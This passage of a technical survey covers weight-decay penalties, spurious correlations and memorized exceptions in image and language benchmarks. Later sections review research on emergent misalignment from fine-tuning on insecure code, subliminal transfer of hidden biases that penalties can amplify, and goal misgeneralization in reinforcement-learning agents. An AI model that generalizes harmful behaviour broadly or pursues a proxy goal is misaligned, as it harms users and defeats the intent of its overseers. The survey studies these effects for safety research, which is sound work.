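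The choice of λ is noisy even with 133 images. At 88% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.8 points, and the search on Waterbirds compared up to 18,000 combinations of settings and epochs. The selected λ therefore depends partly on luck, and the table of best settings shows only the rough size of a useful penalty.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets from vision, language and health care. It found that selecting models by their worst-class accuracy, which requires class labels but not group labels, was surprisingly effective. This should work well on Waterbirds, where each class in the validation set is split evenly between backgrounds. It's less clear why it would work on CelebA, where only 6% of the blond people in the validation set are men. One possible reason is that it rules out networks that rarely predict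 "blond", which are also the ones that fail on blond men.

Yang and colleagues also found that existing methods help with only some kinds of group imbalance. They found that worst-group accuracy trades off against other important measures, so the λ that maximizes it may not be the best choice overall.

### Core features in ERM networks

A penalty on all the weights makes most sense if ERM networks fail to learn the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether this happens by training ResNet50 with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds. They measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

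| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that never saw an exception recognized about 94% of the birds once the background was removed. The network in the last row was trained without backgrounds and so could not learn the proxy, but its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was still only 75.2%. Some of the errors on Waterbirds may therefore come from unfamiliar backgrounds distracting the network rather than from the proxy rule.

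These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have had the core feature before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small network on images made of two halves. The top half, the proxy, showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, the core feature, showed one of a harder pair, such as a coat or a dress. When the halves always matched in training, the network's worst-group accuracy was zero. Yet a logistic regression on its internal features could classify the bottom half well when it showed digits or clothes, though not when it showed the hardest pair, cars and trucks. When the halves didn't match in 1% or 5% of the training images, the regression worked for every pair.

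Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) reduces a trained network's reliance on spurious features by retraining only the last layer, as Menon and colleagues had done. It uses held-out data with equal numbers from each group, which worked significantly better than reusing the training data. DFR suits Waterbirds well because a network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a new last layer can reduce the background's contribution without changing the bird's.

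Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to test whether group DRO learns better features than ERM. They tuned group DRO's weight decay, learning rate and group adjustment C for worst-group accuracy, but did not tune ERM for it.

| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | ERM | Group DRO with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 68.8% | 90.6% |
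| After retraining the last layer | 91.1% | 90.0% |

After Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer, none of the methods that reweight groups or classes beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of their datasets. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from how its last layer weighted the features. When they varied the regularization of ERM networks directly, strong regularization did not significantly improve the features on most of the benchmarks. Architecture and pretraining made a much larger difference.

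If that is right, a strong penalty on the whole network is an indirect tool. With two classes, ResNet50 has about 4,000 weights in its last layer and over 23 million before it. Retraining only the last layer, with a penalty on that layer alone if necessary, addresses the same problem without changing the other weights.

In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.5% on MultiNLI, compared with 76.0% for group DRO. Although ERM and group DRO have similar features, as measured by retraining, retraining ERM isn't necessarily as good as group DRO.

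### Why retraining the last layer works

Some researchers had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data had no better group balance than the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested two explanations for this.

The first hypothesis was that training bunches the features of each class around a single point, determined mostly by the majority examples, while the features of held-out data do not bunch this way. Retraining the last layer on held-out data would then lead to the max-margin classifier for those features, which might be less biased. The experiments did not support this. The features had not bunched up completely after more than three times the usual number of steps, and the retrained last layer had not reached the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number. The smallest margin in a group was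 also a poor predictor of accuracy on that group, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

The last layer is a linear model trained with the logistic loss and no penalty, so this result matches the slow convergence that Soudry and colleagues proved.

The second explanation was group balance. The experiments varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. At a given balance, retraining's worst-group accuracy also closely followed that of ERM trained on data with that balance. The average correlation was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments and about 0.75 on CelebA.

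Earlier methods that improved worst-group accuracy without group labels did so by implicitly balancing the groups. One used half of the Waterbirds validation set, which is far more balanced than the training set. Another gave extra weight to held-out examples that the ERM network got wrong, many of which are exceptions to the spurious correlation.

These results did not involve a strong penalty. The paper trained its ERM networks using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.00001. At these settings, weight decay would shrink the weights by less than 0.002% over a whole Waterbirds run. The paper retrained the last layer with no penalty. It plots worst-group accuracy without giving exact figures, so the comparison below omits its scores.

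### Penalties on features instead of weights

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, penalize the last layer's use of particular features instead of the size of the weights. They compute two differences between the groups' average features. Δ_spur is the difference between backgrounds for the same kind of bird, and Δ_core is the difference between kinds of bird on the same background. Their method, SCER, adds a term to the group DRO loss that grows when the last layer relies on Δ_spur and shrinks when it relies on Δ_core.

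Their theorem assumes two classes, two backgrounds, features that follow a bell curve with the same spread Σ in every group, and almost no exceptions in training. If β contains the last layer's weights, the error on exceptions is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta\cdot\Delta_{\text{spur}}-\beta\cdot\Delta_{\text{core}}}{2\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the normal curve. Suppose that, in units of the spread, the two backgrounds differ by 2 along β and the two kinds of bird by 4. Exceptions then have an error of Φ(−1), or 16%, and ordinary examples of Φ(−3), or 0.1%.

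Doubling β leaves the formula unchanged, so shrinking the last layer does not by itself help exceptions. An L2 penalty can help only if it also changes the direction of β. The formula gives a reason to penalize reliance on the proxy directly. Unlike the theorem, the method takes the absolute value of each coordinate of the two differences, so its good scores are better evidence for the method than for the proof.

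Without its two new terms, SCER is group DRO and reaches 89.0% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 91.4% at its best setting. In a harder test, one of the four groups was removed from the training set of a colored-digit dataset. Worst-group accuracy was 10.0% for reweighting, 44.1% for group DRO and 59.6% for SCER. A penalty on the proxy direction may still help a group with no training examples, which no weight on the loss can do.

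Park and colleagues do not state their weight decay or include it in their hyperparameter search. They do compare against ElRep, which puts norm penalties on the features. ElRep's published scores are good, at 88.8% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. But when Park and colleagues ran it on pictures of cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds, it reached 72.1%, 10 points below ERM. The norm penalty may not transfer well to new datasets, or Park and colleagues may not have found the right strength for it. The same doubt applies to any baseline that the proposers of a new method have tuned.

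### Scores across papers

The table lists worst-group accuracies for ResNet50 on the image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI. Park and colleagues reprinted the other two teams' figures and ran SCER under each team's protocol.

| Protocol | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| | Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 66.8 |
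| | Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| | DFR | 91.0 | 90.4 | 68.5 |
| | SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 76.8 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
| | SCER | 91.7 | 91.9 | 77.9 |

Only rows within one protocol are comparable. ERM's score on Waterbirds differs by 16 points between the first two protocols, and group DRO's by 12 between the last two. The 78.6% for group DRO is close to the 76.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got with the default penalty, possibly because Park and colleagues, following the protocol of Yang and colleagues, did not search over λ. The three best Waterbirds scores under the last two protocols are within a point of each other, and the dataset contains some wrong labels, so their order means little.

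All of these methods use group labels to choose the final model. Group DRO and SCER also need them for every training example, while DFR needs them only for the held-out set. On the image datasets, DFR matches the others with far fewer labels and without a strong penalty. On MultiNLI, group DRO and SCER still perform clearly better.

The backbone also affects worst-group accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA using ERM and DFR with a pretrained ConvNeXt network. Their Waterbirds result is about 6 points above the 91.1% they got using the same method with ResNet50. Sagawa and colleagues gained slightly more on Waterbirds, 7.7 points, by adding the strong penalty to group DRO.

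## Evidence on memorized exceptions and proxies beyond labelled groups

The benchmarks all use a proxy that researchers had already identified. When the proxy is unknown, researchers cannot give the exceptions extra weight, so they have to apply the norm penalty to the plain average loss.

### How memorization removes the corrective signal

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) argue that a spurious correlation harms a network only when the network can also memorize the exceptions, because it then has no training errors left to learn from.

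They showed this with a small synthetic dataset. Each example has a core feature that determines the label, a proxy that agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and half of the test examples, and random noise features. The proxy's scale is five times larger, so the model learns it first.

In one run without the noise features, the model learned the proxy and got the ordinary examples right, after which it could lower its loss only by improving on the exceptions. It shifted to the core feature and classified new exceptions correctly. In a second run with the noise features, the model used them to fit the training exceptions, reached zero training loss, and failed on new exceptions. A version with two proxies showed the same difference, with accuracy on the smallest group no better than chance when the model could memorize.

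The gradient explains why. In logistic regression, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to its residual r, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right label. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², training settles at

$$w = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,y_i\,x_i$$

Bayat and colleagues use this formula in their proof. The rest of the calculation is not theirs. Let $r_o$ be the residual of the ordinary examples and $r_e$ that of the exceptions, and ignore noise in the core feature and the proxy. Then

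$$\text{core weight} \propto 0.9\,r_o + 0.1\,r_e, \qquad \text{proxy weight} \propto 5\,(0.9\,r_o - 0.1\,r_e)$$

The model labels a new exception correctly if the core weight is more than five times the proxy weight, which requires $r_e > 8.3\,r_o$. The model must therefore keep fitting the training exceptions much worse than the ordinary examples. Memorizing the exceptions shrinks $r_e$, which removes the pull towards the core feature.

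A strong L2 penalty does not bring it back, because as λ grows, all the scores shrink, every residual approaches 0.5, and the ratio $r_e/r_o$ approaches 1, far short of the 8.3 needed. Giving the groups equal weight changes the condition to $r_e > 0.92\,r_o$, which a strong penalty satisfies.

To put numbers on λ, suppose there are many more noise features than examples, and the squared length of each example's noise vector equals the number of examples. The equations then have these solutions:

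| Training | Can the model memorize? | New exceptions labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | only if λ is below about 0.08 |
| ERM | yes | at no λ |
| Reweighting | yes | only if λ is above about 7 |

In this model, no penalty turns a failing ERM classifier into a working one. Under reweighting, a strong penalty does exactly that.

Bayat and colleagues also state a theorem for the limit in which the dataset grows and λ shrinks to zero. Without noise features, the trained classifier follows the core feature, and with them it follows the proxy on every new example. The printed conditions look too weak, because they only require the number of noise features to grow faster than log n. A linear model can't memorize n/10 exceptions with far fewer than n/10 noise features, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

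One experiment estimated how much a real network's prediction on each Waterbirds training image depends on having that image in the training set. Under ERM, this dependence was stronger for exceptions than for ordinary images, as expected if the network had memorized the exceptions. Group DRO reduced the dependence somewhat for waterbirds on land.

### Using held-out mistakes instead of group labels

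Their remedy, memorization-aware training (MAT), looks for exceptions without group labels. It first trains two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the data, and has each one predict the labels of the other half. Neither network can have memorized those examples, so its mistakes tend to fall on the exceptions. The main network then trains on the loss

$$\ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x_i) + \log p^{\text{ho}}(\cdot\mid x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

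where f(x) contains the network's scores and $p^{\text{ho}}$ contains the calibrated held-out probabilities.

Suppose the auxiliary networks follow a proxy that is right 90% of the time. At the start of training, the shifted scores give the right label a probability of 0.9 on ordinary examples and 0.1 on exceptions, so the residuals are 0.1 and 0.9. The shift therefore acts like group weights, making each exception count 9 times as much as an ordinary example, which is enough to favor the core feature in the calculation above. The gradient on the proxy weight is 5 × (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 0, whereas under ERM it starts at 2, four times the gradient on the core weight.

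These are the worst-group accuracies that Bayat and colleagues report:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| ERM | validation | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| MAT | validation | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| ERM | none | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| Group DRO on inferred groups | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
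| MAT | none | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |

Without group labels, MAT matches or slightly beats fully labelled group DRO on the image datasets, but on CivilComments it is less than a point better than ERM. Group DRO on inferred groups, which uses the same held-out mistakes as MAT to guess the groups, does about as well as MAT on three datasets and 4 points better on CivilComments. Most of the gain seems to come from finding the exceptions rather than from the method that then uses them.

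Bayat and colleagues' ERM baseline is weak. They tried 16 random combinations of settings, with weight decay λ between 0.000001 and 0.001, whereas Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with ERM after a much larger search that included strong penalties. Weight decay shrinks to zero in Bayat and colleagues' theorem and stays small in their experiments, so they did not test whether a strong penalty would make MAT better or unnecessary.

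It is also unclear whether MAT's benefit would last through very long training. The paper's appendix shows that a shift changes the classifier to which logistic regression converges, whereas reweighting does not. But that shift grows with the norm of the weights, while the shift in the MAT loss is fixed, so its effect should fade during training, as the effect of a group weight does. The benchmark experiments also used early stopping, choosing the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy.

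### Exceptions and labelling errors

A waterbird photographed on land and a landbird on land that someone has mislabelled "waterbird" look the same to the background rule. Both have a label that contradicts the background, and the network can memorize either one through its quirks. In the formula for w, an example's own noise features add

$$\frac{r_i\,\sigma_\epsilon^2 d}{n\lambda}$$

to its score, where $\sigma_\epsilon^2 d$ is the squared length of its noise vector. Since r is at most 1, the penalty caps what memorization can contribute, and the cap is the same for every example. Nothing in it depends on whether the label is right.

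Once the network learns the core feature, the bird itself, it fits the real waterbird without memorizing it, but the mislabelled landbird's label still conflicts with the bird in the image. A strong penalty then leaves only the mislabelled image misfit, as desired. If the network never learns the core feature, the penalty leaves both images misfit. As the residual calculation showed, this is the likely outcome under ERM, where a few exceptions carry little weight.

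Group weights increase the influence of exceptions on the objective, but they do the same for labelling errors. If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land in Waterbirds had the wrong label, 35 of them would join the 56 real waterbirds on land, because the label defines the group. The group would then be 38% errors, and reweighting would count each error about 38 times as much as a correctly labelled landbird on land. A perfect bird recognizer would score only 62% on that group, so group DRO would keep raising its weight. MAT has a similar weakness, since a mislabelled image, like a real exception, gets a held-out prediction that disagrees with its label.

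Blocking memorization can also reduce accuracy on new inputs. Bayat and colleagues trained models on a smooth function of a core feature, with random errors added to the targets, until the training loss was below 0.000001. When the inputs contained a little example-specific noise, the model learned the function well and used the noise to memorize the errors, which did not hurt its predictions on new inputs. With ten times as much noise, it learned only part of the function. With no noise, it learned a distorted function that passed through every wrong target. The training loss was equally low in all three cases, so only held-out data could distinguish them. They also cite Feldman and Zhang, who found that memorizing rare examples can improve accuracy on similar test examples.

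Ghitu and colleagues argue that a weight penalty applies regardless of which inputs matter, so a penalty strong enough to suppress a shortcut also hampers learning from the core features.

### Broad and narrow rules in language models

Language models provide a harder case, in which the training data contain no exceptions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. The training data are consistent with both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (behave badly in general), so something else must determine which one a model learns.

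*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) cites work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who concluded that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment because it takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. If so, penalizing the norm of that change would favor general misalignment over narrow misalignment.

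Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences, though not a stronger weight penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, each with 5,400 examples. They measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions (the broad rule) and to questions from the training domain (the narrow rule). One defence was an L2 penalty on how far the model's internal activations moved from those of the original model. Another penalized the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities. A third mixed in 5% harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned their answers much lower probability than an aligned model did.

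| Training data | No defence (broad / narrow) | L2 on activations | KL penalty | Selected harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 3.6% / 53.0% | 0.4% / 25.7% | 0.3% / 52.8% |
| Legal | 25.3% / 22.7% | 26.8% / 22.0% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 0.8% / 21.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% / 51.7% | 20.2% / 51.3% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 1.5% / 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% / 16.8% | 24.4% / 17.7% | 2.0% / 6.6% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

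The L2 penalty on activations had almost no effect at any of the five strengths tested, though even the largest may have been too weak. The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by over 90%, but it also cut the narrow behavior by between 31% and 62%. In a separate test, it stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators. The model scored 0 to 1% under the KL penalty, compared with 30 to 38% under ordinary fine-tuning. The added data suppressed the broad rule and left the narrow one intact. These examples act as exceptions because the broad rule gives the wrong answer on them. Each figure comes from a single run scored by another language model, so small differences mean little.

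All these runs used a weight decay of 0.01. At their learning rate and number of steps, that would shrink the trained weights by less than 0.02%, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a substantial norm penalty.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by changing the learning-rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and searched for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a clearly better alignment score. They found no such pair. In most cases, broad misalignment rose as the training loss fell, so stopping early would limit misalignment mainly by teaching the model less of the task.

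Other researchers doubt that there is a single broad rule. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts whose internal representations were closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the data, such as response length. A comparison of norms on a few datasets may therefore not hold for others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalization as contested.

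#### A penalty that strengthened a hidden bias

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of weight penalties on a learned behavior. In subliminal learning, a language model instructed to love cats, for example, generates sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers without the instruction, often comes to prefer cats too.

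Feng and colleagues expected that regularization might limit this, but found the opposite. They used adapters, which restrict the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions, called the rank. With 25,800 number sequences, a model with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned model.

Without a penalty, adapters of rank 128 and 256 trained on 10,000 sequences barely picked up the preference. With a tuned L1 or L2 penalty, both picked it up at least about as strongly as an unpenalized rank-8 adapter. The penalty also strengthened a bias that the first model passed on through ordinary written answers, after filters had removed any answers that mentioned the bias's subject.

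The penalty strength was tuned for each penalty and rank, and each configuration was reported at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. The results therefore show that a penalty can amplify a hidden bias, but not how often an arbitrary penalty does. The penalty also pulls the model towards its pretrained weights, whereas the one used on Waterbirds pulls it towards zero.

Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization favors simpler solutions and that the simpler solution here expresses the preference. On one reading, a model can fit the numbers either by memorizing many small regularities or by adopting the one preference that helps explain them all, and a penalty discourages memorization. On Waterbirds with group weights, the same pressure leads the model to rely on the bird, because the bird is what the examples have in common. Here the examples share the unwanted trait, so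 the penalty would favor that trait.

### Goal misgeneralization

Reinforcement learning agents can also learn a proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right in the default levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that the trained agent runs to the end of the level and typically ignores a coin placed in the middle.

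The successful remedies change the training levels. In the replication, agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level went for the coin wherever it was. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two objectives in grid worlds. Maximizing the average reward, which is similar to ERM, led to misgeneralization. Methods that aim to minimize the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. Minimizing the largest shortfall resembles group DRO, with levels in place of groups.

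Literature searches found no experiment that varies weight decay and measures which goal an agent learns. The searches did not cover reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, which can also learn shortcuts. The existing results on L2 penalties in reinforcement learning concern performance. *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites an earlier finding that an L2 penalty helped agents on unseen levels and slightly lowered their training scores. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found that an L2 penalty did not help an agent that plays Atari games. Neither result shows which goal an agent learned, because agents with different goals can score the same. When a game's coin is always at the end of the level, for example, an agent that seeks the coin does as well as one that runs to the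 end.

### Norm penalties as a safeguard against proxy goals

The argument for a penalty is that memorization can hide a proxy goal. An agent or language model with such a goal may meet a few training situations where the proxy gives the wrong answer. If it can memorize them, its training record looks perfect and its goal doesn't change. A penalty makes those situations harder to memorize, so they stay visible as errors. On Waterbirds, the ERM network with a strong penalty misclassified most of its worst training group, which would alert anyone who inspected the errors to a problem. They could then correct the training data or give the errors more weight.

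In image classifiers, strong penalties leave exceptions misfit and giving exceptions more weight helps, but combining the two steps has had mixed results. Just Train Twice, which uses a short first run instead of a strong penalty, barely beat ERM in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. Methods that use mistakes on held-out data did much better in the experiments of Bayat and colleagues, and they do not need a strong penalty.

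Strong L2 regularization may fail to prevent reliance on a proxy for two main reasons. The proxy may be the rule with the smaller norm, as it is in the linear model when exceptions make up less than about 13% of the data. The training data may also contain no exceptions. If the coin is always at the end of the level, reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit every training example, and a penalty can only favor whichever rule needs smaller weights. Suppose a linear model has a core feature and a proxy that agree on every example, with the proxy on a scale five times larger. The smallest weights that give a score of 1 are 1/26 on the core feature and 5/26 on the proxy. The proxy then supplies 25/26 of the score and determines the answer whenever the two disagree. A stronger penalty shrinks both weights without changing their ratio.

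The data may also contain exceptions that nobody has marked. In that setting, the strong penalty harmed ERM on Waterbirds, and the two-feature ridge example shows how this can happen even when the core feature is exact. The harm is not universal, since Idrissi and colleagues got their best ERM results on CelebA with a strong penalty. However, they had group labels for choosing among the runs, and no such labels exist for a goal that nobody has identified.

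Applying any of these findings to goals is extrapolation. A classifier's proxy is a feature of its input, whereas a goal affects long sequences of actions, and nobody knows whether a proxy goal requires smaller weights than the intended one. In the 2021 experiments, the part of an agent that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward also learned different proxies, so a single penalty could affect them differently. The language-model results are more relevant to goals, and in those a weight penalty strengthened an unwanted trait.

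Researchers could test this directly in CoinRun by moving the coin away from the end in a small share of the training levels, varying that share and the weight decay separately, and counting how often the agent goes past a coin placed in the middle of a new level. Comparing runs with and without extra weight on the altered levels would show whether weight decay alone changes the goal the agent learns or, as with the image classifiers, mostly matters when the objective already gives the exceptions extra weight.
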